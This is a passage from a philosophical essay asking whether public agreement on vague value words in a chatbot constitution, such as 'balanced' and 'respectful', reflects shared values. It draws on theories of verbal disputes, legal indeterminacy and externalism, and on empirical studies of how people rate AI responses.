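The voter who wants a calm chatbot may also accept both rules if asked. That does not show that she shared them when she voted, because neither was part of what she meant by "balanced". If shared beliefs counted even when they were not part of what people meant by a word, any two people could turn a verbal agreement into a real one by finding something else they both believed.

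The blocs could evade the test by replacing "balanced" with another disputed word. All three accept that every side should get the space it is due, for example, but they may disagree about "due" just as they do about "balanced". In such cases Chalmers recommends repeating the procedure. Without "due", "fair" and "deserve", the blocs are left with their two modest rules.

Rawls states the concept of justice with words such as "arbitrary" and "proper", which people also understand differently, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people who share the concept share only words. Chalmers discusses a follower of Kant and a consequentialist who disagree about which acts are right. If they give up the word "right", they can still argue about what people ought to do, but if they give up every moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks the dispute is probably still substantive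 and that they just have no other words for it. He calls such disputes *bedrock*. The same should be true of agreement, so two people who can't restate a moral conviction without using "ought" may still share it.

He thinks that few words are bedrock, and "balanced" is unlikely to be one of them. The blocs can say a great deal about what they want by talking about space, evidence and public opinion. If they can't find a further point of agreement in those terms, they probably don't have one.

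Chalmers's variation of the test, which matters for survey design, replaces the disputed word with numbered versions, one for each meaning. For example, balance-1 could mean equal space and balance-2 could mean space in proportion to the evidence. A voter asked which she wants in the answer about vaccines might reply that "balanced" really means balance-1, but that on vaccines she prefers truth to balance, so the chatbot should give response Y. She would then disagree with bloc V about the word but agree with it about what the chatbot should say.

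The table leaves out such voters because it records which responses people prefer. Asking people which response was "more balanced" would put this voter in bloc E, although she wants what bloc V wants. The results could then suggest a deep conflict over values when people only used the word differently. But asking only which response people preferred might not reveal that she valued balance but thought accuracy more important.

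### Can people who mean different things still disagree?

James could end the argument about the squirrel by distinguishing two senses because nothing depended on which sense people chose. Chalmers points out that sometimes the choice does matter. A court may need to settle what counts as "murder", and the effect of a contract may depend on the meaning of one word. A chatbot's constitution is a similar case. If it contains the word "balanced" and the chatbot has to answer a question about vaccines, pointing out that the word has three senses won't help much.

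Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how people can have a real dispute even if they mean different things by the same word. One example is an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both speakers knew how fast he was and which races he had won, but one used "athlete" for animals as well as people, and the other used it only for people. So both may have spoken truly when one said that Secretariat was an athlete and the other said that he was not.

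They still disagreed about how to use "athlete" in a discussion of who deserves that kind of praise. Plunkett and Sundell call such a dispute a *metalinguistic negotiation*. Each speaker uses the word in their own way and thereby presses a view about how it ought to be used, without openly discussing the word.

Suppose two people argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One follows the United Nations in counting any act that inflicts severe suffering to punish someone or get information. The other follows a former US Justice Department practice of requiring pain at the level of death, organ failure or the permanent impairment of a significant body function. Their argument matters even though they define the word differently, because people condemn and prosecute what they call torture.

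E and V could have the same kind of argument about case 1. E says that X is the more balanced response, and V says that Y is. If by "balanced" E means equal space and V means space in proportion to the evidence, both are right. But they want the chatbot's instruction interpreted in incompatible ways, and what the chatbot tells people about vaccines depends on whose interpretation is used.

If Plunkett and Sundell are right, people can really disagree even when they mean different things by a word. A defender of the vote therefore can't conclude that E and V share a concept of balance just because they obviously disagree about it. Philosophers have often reasoned this way about moral words, and Plunkett and Sundell count Dworkin among them. A sceptic likewise can't assume that people who mean different things are just talking past one another.

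Metalinguistic negotiation can't turn a verbal agreement into an agreement on a value, however. At most, it suggests that the blocs might have agreed to make "balanced" the word whose meaning they dispute. Countries do something similar when they ban torture before settling what counts as torture. But bloc E would have to be willing to accept V's meaning if it won, even though E would then get the response it likes less in cases 1 and 2. A vote for the sentence doesn't show that E is willing to do this.

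Two objections to the theory of metalinguistic negotiation bear on the vote. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* argues that speakers can convey a view about how to use a word only if they know that they mean different things by it. Otherwise they would be strangely unaware of what they were communicating. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that these negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values, and that an account of value talk needs stronger commitments than they provide.

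The objection about awareness seems right about the voters, since a person who presses "Agree" without suspecting that anyone reads "balanced" differently is not negotiating over its meaning. But she may already disagree with the others. Plunkett and Sundell treat disagreement as a state that people can be in without having spoken to each other, as a living philosopher can disagree with Hegel. A voter in bloc E and a voter in bloc V want incompatible things from the chatbot before either has heard of the other.

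Marques's objection is harder to assess because people usually care about a word because of something else. Plunkett and Sundell accept this. In their view, the speakers on the radio were arguing about the word "athlete" because they disagreed over whether a horse deserves a certain kind of praise. One could reasonably say that the praise was the real subject. The choice between these descriptions makes little practical difference for E and V, who want different answers about vaccines either way.

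## How differently do people read the same value words?

Real voters don't announce their rules for balance as the invented blocs did, so researchers must infer what they mean from the statements they accept and the ratings they give. If two people read a chatbot's frank reply about the hopeless business plan and only one rates it as respectful, they may mean different things by "respectful". But there are other possible explanations. One may think the plan is rather good and read the reply as a sneer. Both may find the reply a little cold, but one may have a stricter standard for calling it respectful. Or one may not have been paying attention. A sceptic who says that the public agreed only on words is relying on the first explanation, which most rating studies can't distinguish from the others.

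### Principles and their applications

The classic evidence is about democracy. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) sampled one per cent of the registered voters in two university cities, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent agreed with each of five abstract statements, including "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy" and a statement that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions.

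They also asked about ten applications, including whether a Communist should be allowed to make a speech in the city in favour of Communism and whether only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on spending taxes. None of the ten produced 90 per cent agreement, and on six, both cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity. In Tallahassee, 42 per cent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor.

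If the two cities had been the two opinion groups in the 2023 vote, the abstract statements would almost certainly have passed, but "A Black person should be allowed to run for mayor" would have failed, because at most 58 per cent of the Tallahassee sample supported it. This suggests that vague statements win votes, an effect Dong and colleagues did not find in their Polis data, but Prothro and Grigg picked some of the most divisive applications available in 1960. More than three quarters of the voters in each city would have allowed a milder one, a speech in favour of government ownership of the railways and big industries.

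The gap between principle and application doesn't show that voters understood the principles differently. Prothro and Grigg mostly rejected that explanation. They acknowledged that varying interpretations influenced the results, but said their pre-test indicated that the wordings "conveyed common meanings". They thought that people who would silence a Communist were reacting to Communism, not to free speech. If so, these voters understood the principle as others did but made an exception to it.

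That is an inference, though, and a shaky one for some items. Prothro and Grigg think it "virtually self-evident" that an equal chance to influence policy rules out a vote restricted to taxpayers. But influence is vaguer than voting. Such restrictions were common at the time, and a respondent might have thought that people who paid no tax had enough chance to influence policy if they could write to the council about, say, a new swimming pool.

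Education made the biggest difference to the answers. Highly educated voters gave the most democratic response to every application, including those, such as restricting a vote to the well informed, where they had the least to lose. Prothro and Grigg concluded that these voters were more familiar with what the principles logically imply. If so, that is a problem for the sceptic, because a principle must have some content before anyone can learn its implications. But education might instead have made people more tolerant. And even the highly educated reached 90 per cent agreement on only three of the ten applications in Ann Arbor and on none in Tallahassee.

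The political scientist Herbert McClosky studied the subject in "Consensus and Ideology in American Politics" (1964). *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes*, a set of lecture slides on his work, lists his hypotheses. He expected more support for general statements than for their applications, and stronger support among articulate people, though not perfect consensus even among them. The hypotheses fit what Prothro and Grigg had found, but they concern how much people support a principle rather than what they take it to mean.

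People's answers to an interviewer about an application may also differ from what they do. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents did not try to obstruct him.

### How many meanings can one word have?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the different concepts that people attach to the same word. They tested the names of animals and politicians, not value words, but they handled participants' inattention unusually well.

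The first experiment had 1,799 American participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant got one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they were evidently not clicking at random.

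The researchers then used a statistical model to group people with similar answers into clusters. The model adds a cluster only if doing so predicts the answers sufficiently better. They set the noise level so that two people in the same cluster should agree 88 per cent of the time, about as often as a single person agreed with herself. They treated each cluster as a different concept.

With up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A sample will miss some clusters, so they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many of the species in a trap turn up only once, there are probably others that the trap missed. The basic formula is

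estimated total = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where n is the number of people, S is the number of clusters found, f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose that 100 people form 12 clusters, of which four have one member and two have two. The estimate is 12 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 16. Marti and colleagues used a refinement that also takes account of clusters with three and four members. Their estimates ran from about 5 to 50 concepts per word, which they summarise as at least ten to thirty.

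The large number of clusters matters because people were spread across them. The probability that two random people shared a cluster was only about 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians.

The clusters show that people associate different things with a word, or believe different things about what it names. Neither is enough to show that most people mean different things by "finch". Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still point to the same birds in the garden. The politicians are a clearer case, since people who disagree about whether Joe Biden is more like Barack Obama or Bernie Sanders are all talking about the same man.

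Marti and colleagues report an average reliability between different people of 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent across the words, and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But the 33 per cent figure can't be a plain rate of agreement, because each question had only two answers. If a share p of people choose the first, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. The 50 per cent average therefore probably shouldn't be read as a plain rate of agreement either.

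The second experiment comes closer to testing value words. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about whether various adjectives applied to an animal or a politician. Nearly all agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but split over whether he is interesting. Unlike "feathered," the words "graceful" and "interesting" express approval, but so does "humble," which caused very little disagreement, so expressing approval doesn't seem to explain the splits by itself. Marti and colleagues grant that people may have differed about what "interesting" means rather than about Trump, and their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

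The most useful result for the 2023 vote is that people often misjudged how many others agreed with them. In the first experiment, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was near zero or as high as 80. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared thought they were in the majority. Guesses did rise when agreement was very high, so participants weren't ignoring the question.

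If people make the same mistake about "respectful", a voter who wanted the chatbot to go easy on the business plan would have assumed that most other supporters of the rule wanted that too. Nobody in the experiment judged a word like "respectful", so this is a plausible guess, but it would explain how people could disagree about a rule without suspecting it.

### Do Republicans and Democrats see the same slant?

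The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge whether answers from language models were politically slanted, which is roughly the opposite of "balanced". According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing anonymised answers from 24 models head to head on 30 political topics.

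*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed to a surprising extent about the political slant of AI models' answers. People thought that nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. One answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was that the death penalty should be abolished. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people judged it to be left-leaning. People found the answers less slanted when the researchers told models to be neutral. A Google model, for example, gave strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty.

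Democrats complained about answers that favoured their own party, which they would not have done if "slanted" just meant "unhelpful to my side". This is decent evidence that Democrats and Republicans share some idea of slant. Differences in threshold also matter less when people compare two answers, because they can say which one leans further left without deciding how much of a lean is acceptable.

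The agreement is only partial. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later run, from the late summer of 2025, in which Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of five major models, and Democrats saw left-wing slant in only three. The averages don't show whether the two parties apply different standards or have different beliefs about where the middle of American opinion lies.

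The study also leaves out the questions on which people are most likely to read "balanced" differently. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall focused on questions about values that facts alone can't resolve. On the death penalty, the invented blocs E and V might be happy with the same answer. The researchers did not ask about topics like vaccines and autism, on which those two blocs disagree. Hall told Harrison that the team plans to test questions with clear factual answers. Hall thinks people may perceive even a "just the facts" tone as biased.

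Hall's essay also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as higher in quality. How encouraging this is depends on who decided which answers were unslanted. If the researchers relied on each evaluator's own judgment, a Democrat and a Republican could both prefer answers they considered "unslanted" while preferring different answers, and so agree on little more than the word.

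### Who finds a reply sensitive or harmful?

Nobody seems to have asked different groups to rate the same chatbot replies for respect. In the closest study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, and what they called sensitivity and openness. Each person rated five replies on all five scales, and each reply had about three raters on average.

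Conservatives rated the replies as 27.9 per cent more sensitive than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 58 per cent more sensitive than white participants did. Men rated them as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they presumably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the size of the rating. (The paper's abstract attaches the 27.9 per cent to emotional awareness, for which the main text gives 27 per cent.)

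Conservatives probably aren't just more generous raters, because they should then also have rated the replies as less toxic and more helpful, and the researchers found no significant political difference on either scale. Those null results don't prove that there is no difference, but something about sensitivity in particular seems to divide the groups.

It is less clear that they meant different things by "sensitive". Ali and colleagues gave everyone a definition of each quality beforehand to keep interpretations consistent. This should have removed some differences in meaning, though people can also interpret a definition differently. The remaining differences might reflect different beliefs about how a reply would affect the people it described.

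Ali and colleagues report that raters disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases, but they counted any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement. If three people all like a reply and each tosses a coin to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", they will give identical ratings only a quarter of the time. By this measure they disagree in 75 per cent of cases, even though they have no real disagreement.

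A better measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group the researchers checked. So two liberals or two women often disagreed, and we can infer fairly little from a person's group about how she will apply the word.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why people disagree. They used DICES, a 2023 dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in the same 350 conversations with users who were trying to provoke it.

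The researchers described each conversation by features such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". An algorithm then looked for simple rules that reproduced each rater's judgements, for example that a response is unsafe if a user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject. The researchers compared these rules with rules derived from expert judgements. They had first tried the method on a language model, telling it to treat weapons as safe in one test and drugs as safe in another, and the rules reflected the difference.

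Some raters marked a response as unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although their instructions were to judge only the chatbot. Oesterling and colleagues call this a misunderstanding of the task, but someone who saw only the ratings could easily mistake it for a disagreement about safety. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these judgements to gaps in the policy, which had no rule on whether such responses were acceptable.

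They also found differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot later talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to judge this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

This study separates the explanations better than the others do, but not completely. The algorithm finds the rules, and the researchers then decide whether a rule shows a mistake, a gap in the policy or a difference in values. A rater who disliked the question about Everest may have thought a "safe" chatbot must correct false beliefs. Or she may have meant the same thing by "safe" as the other raters, but thought it more harmful than they did to leave a flat-Earther uncorrected. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity is often hard to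 distinguish from a difference in values, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values.

Simpler designs can help with parts of the problem. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters scored AI-generated images from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found them and again for how harmful other people would find them, and said why an image might be harmful. This lets a squeamish person report her own reaction without claiming that everyone would share it. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes measures of how much different groups' scores respond to the severity of a case. Two people who agree about what makes one image worse than another may rank ten images in the same order but set different thresholds for harm, so that one calls only the worst two harmful and the other calls eight of them harmful.

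### Difficult cases and ordinary ones

Researchers usually study cases where they expect disagreement. The users in DICES were trying to provoke the chatbot, Ali and colleagues generated their replies with a model that had no safety filtering, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose contentious political topics. Studying such cases is a sensible way to understand disagreement but a poor way to find out how common it is.

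*PluriHarms* (2026) deliberately covers both agreement and disagreement about harm. Its American raters judged users' prompts rather than chatbot replies. Ratings depended on both the prompt's content and who was judging it, and raters differed enough that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than predictions that assumed a consensus.

Most chatbot requests are much more mundane than questions about flat-Earthers or the death penalty, and hardly anyone would defend a reply that insults a user for asking about bus times. A high rate of disagreement on those two topics is almost no evidence of how often voters would disagree over ordinary requests. Researchers could measure that by showing people a random sample of ordinary conversations, and the rate might be quite low.

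## Can a word that people apply differently still have a determinate meaning?

Suppose researchers show people ordinary conversations with a chatbot and find that they often disagree about which replies are respectful. This wouldn't show, as a sceptic would claim, that nothing settles what "respectful" means in those cases. The English case of *Garner v Burr* (1951) shows why. Parliament had made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put a chicken coop on iron wheels and towed it along a road with his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle, but the appeal court held that it was.

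Everyone involved was competent in English. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, who discusses the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, points out that the courts' disagreement does not by itself show whether the word had a correct application to the coop. In his view, that depends on two legal principles. Courts should pursue Parliament's aim of protecting road surfaces, but they should convict people only under clear laws. One of the courts made a mistake if the two principles together required one verdict, but if they allowed either, the word was indeterminate for Burr's coop until the appeal court ruled.

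So the sceptic needs another premise, that only agreement about how to apply a word can give it a correct application. Dworkin attacked a similar assumption about law, which he called the "semantic sting". If lawyers' shared criteria settled what the law was, two competent lawyers who knew all the facts could never sincerely disagree about it, because their disagreement would show that there was no law on the point. Yet lawyers disagree in this way all the time and don't think it pointless. Endicott adds that a crude version of this view would absurdly make Burr's guilt depend on whether English speakers in 1951 were inclined to call a chicken coop on wheels a vehicle.

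This leaves the sceptic's conclusion unproved, but to refute it, someone has to explain what else could settle the meaning of "respectful".

### Cases that every reading settles

The legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that people could not communicate at all unless general words had a "core of settled meaning". A penumbra of debatable cases surrounds this core, and in those cases "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". On this view, disagreement about whether "respectful" favours frankness about a hopeless business plan casts no doubt on whether it forbids insulting a user who asks for bus times.

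Lon Fuller objected that the meaning of a word can't fix even the core. In his example, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer retells, some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule probably wasn't meant to keep out memorials. "Respectful" has similar cases. If a user asks for a rude speech for her brother's fortieth birthday, the chatbot may write things that would be outrageous in a reply about buses, but hardly anyone would call the speech disrespectful.

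Fuller's truck example shows that the core depends on a rule's purpose as well as its words, but there is still a core. Someone who drives through the park to save five minutes breaks the rule on any sensible view of its words and purpose. Endicott similarly argues that an ordinary car counts as a vehicle in road traffic law because the reasons for using the word there clearly support applying it to cars.

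Philosophers of language call a more precise version of Hart's idea *supervaluationism*. A principle determinately favours response X over response Y if every admissible reading of the principle favours X. If some admissible readings favour X and others don't, there is no determinate answer. The *shared core* is the set of cases in which all the admissible readings give the same answer.

In the invented table for "balanced", one bloc of voters wanted to divide the space equally, another by evidence and a third by public opinion. If all three readings are admissible, only case 4, the evenly divided question, is in the shared core. Supervaluationism has a slightly odd result on the other questions. On the vaccine question, for example, one of the two responses is more balanced on every reading, but which one depends on the reading. It is therefore determinately true that one of them is more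 balanced, but not determinately true of either response that it is the more balanced one. The same thing happens in fiction, where a novelist can make it true that her heroine has exactly one sibling without making it true that the sibling is a brother or that the sibling is a sister.

The size of the core depends on which readings are admissible. Excluding a reading can enlarge the core but never shrink it. Without the public-opinion reading, the principle also settles the tax question, and without the equal-space reading it also settles the vaccine question. Adding a single reading can sometimes empty the core. The voter who wanted a calm chatbot has no preference between equally calm responses, even in case 4, so if her reading is admissible, the principle settles nothing in the table.

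It seems better to admit a reading only if a competent speaker could have it without misusing the word in its context. If every voter's reading were admissible, one eccentric among a thousand people could leave the core empty. The organisers could require a minimum share of voters behind each reading, such as five per cent, but the figure would be arbitrary. In the public constitution, the principle on balance contains the phrase "balanced and objective information", so the competent-speaker test would probably exclude the reading of the voter who wanted a calm chatbot.

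Somebody still has to judge which readings pass this test. They can judge wrongly, just as a dictionary editor can define a word wrongly, so the admissible readings are not simply the ones they choose. The test is also vague. Some people would say that giving a popular falsehood extra space misuses the word "balanced", and others would call it a bad but possible idea of balance. The boundary of the shared core is therefore unclear. Some cases are clearer, since it is hard to think of any competent reading of "respectful" that favours insulting someone for asking about buses.

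### Could the world or the experts settle it?

Some philosophers think that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, a view called *externalism*. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that people on Earth in 1750 already meant H₂O by "water", though nobody yet knew its chemistry, so they would have been mistaken to call the other liquid water. Putnam also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he held that he could still mean elms by "elm" because others in his community knew the difference.

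Tyler Burge imagined a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge held that the patient meant arthritis all along and had a false belief about it. If Putnam and Burge are right, people can apply a word differently and still mean the same thing by it, because some of them are wrong about what it applies to.

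David Brink and Michael Moore have defended versions of this view for legal and moral terms. Roughly, legislators who ban "cruel" punishments ban whatever is really cruel, even if they are mistaken about cruelty. Similarly, the people who voted for "respectful" might all have referred to respect itself. The voter who wants frankness and the voter who wants gentleness would then mean the same value, and at least one of them would be wrong about what it requires.

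The best-known objection is that moral words do not work like "water". *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) summarises an argument by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons against philosophers who think that moral words refer to natural properties. These philosophers must explain how the words come to refer to those properties. One possible explanation is that "right" refers to whichever property causally regulates our practices of praise and blame. Suppose that this property is maximising happiness on Earth, but conformity to certain duties on another planet where people are much like us. On this explanation, their word "right" refers to conformity to those duties.

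Suppose an Earthling says it is right to break a promise in order to help five strangers, and a visitor from the other planet says it is not. Both could be speaking truly about different properties, so, as *Moral Kombat* explains, their disagreement would be merely apparent. But they do seem to disagree about what to do, whereas chemists from Earth and Twin Earth who had compared samples would not think each other wrong about water. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, the core of the objection is that causal theories are plausible for proper names and natural kinds but not for moral terms.

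Some critics accept that the two speakers don't really disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses their view. These critics must explain in some other way why so many people have the intuition that the speakers do disagree. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend their argument against one attempt to debunk it. Plunkett and Sundell's work suggests another reply. If people can really disagree even when they mean different things by a word, the intuition that these two disagree does not show that they mean the same thing by "right".

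That reply may save externalism, but it doesn't help a defender of the vote, who needs the voters to mean the same thing. On a causal version of externalism, two voters might even mean different things by "respectful" if they grew up in communities that praised very different behaviour as respectful. *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms* (Geirsson, 2014) describes Horgan and Timmons's challenge as a choice between an objectionable relativism and indeterminate reference. Americans talk to and correct one another, so they plausibly share one meaning of "respectful". But if several properties regulate their use of the word about equally well, it may not refer to exactly one of them.

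Another difference between respect and arthritis is that the patient defers to his doctor, but few people would defer to an expert on whether respect requires candour about a business plan. Voters may not think there is anything for an expert to know. Most participants in a survey reported in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. This result isn't decisive, because people can be wrong about how their own words work, but it makes it harder to argue that voters intended to refer to an objective moral fact and left the details to whoever could discover it.

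Externalism is more convincing for some parts of what "respectful" covers. An American can want the chatbot to be respectful to users in Seoul without knowing anything about Korean forms of address. There are facts about which ones Koreans find rude, and she would presumably accept a correction from someone who knew them. Likewise, scientists can tell voters who want views given space in proportion to the evidence how strong the evidence on vaccines is. But neither the Korean speaker nor the scientist can tell voters how much candour should matter compared with gentleness.

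### Is there a best interpretation?

Dworkin thought that a legal question could have a right answer even when lawyers disagreed about it. He argued that a judge should look for a "constructive interpretation", which fits the community's legal practice and presents that practice as achieving its purpose. This approach does not rely on hidden properties or experts to supply the answer. An interpreter of the public constitution could similarly look at how people ordinarily use "respectful" and at the other principles the public endorsed, then choose the reading that makes the best sense of them together.

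For the business plan, she might notice that the list calls for both good manners and information the model has good reason to think valid, and conclude that the chatbot should tell the user kindly but clearly that the plan will probably fail. Many of the voters might be happy with this, since a person can want the chatbot to be both frank and gentle.

The usual objection is that interpreters disagree about which interpretation is best. *Constitutional Interpretation*, a Harvard Law Review article, treats the divisions on the US Supreme Court as disputes about how determinate legal texts are, and finds that academics have the same disputes. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies Dworkin's theory to Constitutional AI and asks what happens when past cases support several rules equally well. Dworkin gave an example in which several interpretations are consistent with precedent.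 In Caputo's account, a judge then chooses between them by considering justice, equity, policy or principle, but judges disagree about these too.

But this objection repeats the sceptic's original inference. If disagreement about chicken coops doesn't show that "vehicle" has no correct application, disagreement about interpretations doesn't show that none of them is best. Dworkin can say that some interpreters are mistaken. In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) tentatively concludes that vagueness, ambiguity, balancing tests and even contradictions do not leave judges without law to apply, though he acknowledges a broad consensus among legal scholars that the law sometimes runs out.

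Small differences are a bigger problem for Dworkin. Suppose that driving with bald tyres counts as careless driving. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never seems to make a tyre bald. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald. Dworkin claimed that abstract expressions are not vague in the way that a word like "heap" is. One could defend this view by saying that people who apply an abstract standard such as "careless" must construct a theory of the care that drivers owe one another, and can then use the theory to draw any line they need. Endicott replies that a theory of careless driving would be defective if it implied that losing one molecule of rubber could make someone's driving careless.

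If a brutal verdict on a business plan is softened one word at a time until it is kind, no sensible theory of respect will identify the word that made it respectful. Some philosophers hold that such a series has a sharp boundary but that we can't know where it is. If they are right, each version may either be respectful or not, though nobody could use the word "respectful" to choose between two neighbouring versions. It seems more natural to say that a best interpretation of the word settles many, but not all, of the cases that look open.

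A different worry about the vote is that Dworkin's interpreter chooses a reading partly on moral grounds, so she may choose one that few of the voters had in mind. Even if she is right about respect, she may tell us rather little about the voters.

### A doubt that covers every word

Saul Kripke found a much more radical doubt in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. You work out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5. Your past sums fit both operations. If you protest that you were following a rule for adding, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule in the same way. The sceptic concludes that no fact about you makes it true that you meant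 addition.

Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, considers a traffic law that requires the driver of a motor vehicle to stop at a red light. It is logically possible that blue Mercedes are not "motor vehicles" on Tuesdays. Defining motor vehicles as "wheeled" doesn't rule this out, because the round things on a blue Mercedes might be "whooled" on Tuesdays, and such possibilities never run out. One could equally suggest that the voters of 2023 used "respectful" to mean respectful behaviour until the end of that year and insolence afterwards.

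This argument can't support the sceptic about the vote, because it applies to every word. If nothing settles what "respectful" means, nothing settles what "AI" means either, and the rule that a chatbot must identify itself as an AI is as indeterminate as the rule about respect. The argument also applies even if everyone has agreed about every case so far, so a study of how differently people rate chatbot replies doesn't strengthen it.

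Solum replies that such possibilities are logical but not practical. Nobody drives through a red light because "motor vehicle" might mean something odd. He quotes Kripke's own remark that the paradox "holds no terrors in our daily lives". Pi, in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, claims to prove that neither examples nor verbal statements can determine legal rules, so precedents and statutes do not limit which outcomes are legally correct. If the proofs depend on general limits of words and examples, they should also apply to soup recipes, yet cooks can follow those.

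The sceptic can build a better argument on Kripke's own solution. He suggested that a community counts someone as having mastered a rule if she gives the same answers as everyone else in enough cases, and corrects her if she doesn't. People almost always give the same answers about addition, but they agree much less about respect. The sceptic could therefore argue that Kripke's solution works for "plus" but not for "respectful".

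However, the solution requires agreement in enough cases, not all. Adults will soon correct a child who thinks it is respectful to shout at her grandmother. An adult who thinks respect requires bluntness about business plans will find that some people agree with her and some don't, but none of them will think she misunderstands the word. The community's practice therefore supports a core of settled applications and leaves cases like the business plan open, which is roughly what Hart thought.

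### When more than one answer is left

In the 1970s and 1980s, an American movement called critical legal studies argued that the law settles far less than judges pretend. According to Yablon's *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, the movement saw the relationship between legal doctrine and what legal decision-makers do as loose, or "indeterminate." Yablon claimed that an experienced advocate can always find some authority for whatever position a client wants.

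One of the movement's techniques was to find a counter-rule for every rule. Duncan Kennedy gave an example from contract law. Suppose a builder persuades a customer to pay more for work he has already agreed to do. The promise of extra money is normally unenforceable because the customer gets nothing new in return. But a judge can enforce it by finding that the two had implicitly cancelled their old contract and made a new one. A similar technique works on the public constitution. Someone arguing for a polite reply can cite the principle that requires good manners in every scenario, and an opponent can cite the principle that the model should go along with the conversation "without filter".

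Solum answers by distinguishing three possibilities. Take all the imaginable results of a case, then pick out those that are consistent with the law. The law is *determinate* for the case if exactly one result is consistent with it, and *indeterminate* if every imaginable result is. It is *underdeterminate* if the law rules out some results but leaves several. (Read literally, his definition of underdeterminate also covers cases with only one result left, but he presumably did not intend that.)

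The claim that every case is indeterminate is then easy to refute. Solum observes that the first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, and that nobody breaks the law by eating ice cream at home. Even a creative argument against a rule usually leaves part of it intact. The US Constitution requires the president to be at least 35, and one critic suggested that a court could read this as a requirement of maturity and admit a precocious 34-year-old. Solum points out that this reading would still exclude a very immature 11-year-old. Even in the hardest cases, there are some results a court will not reach, such as declaring that Mickey Mouse is president.

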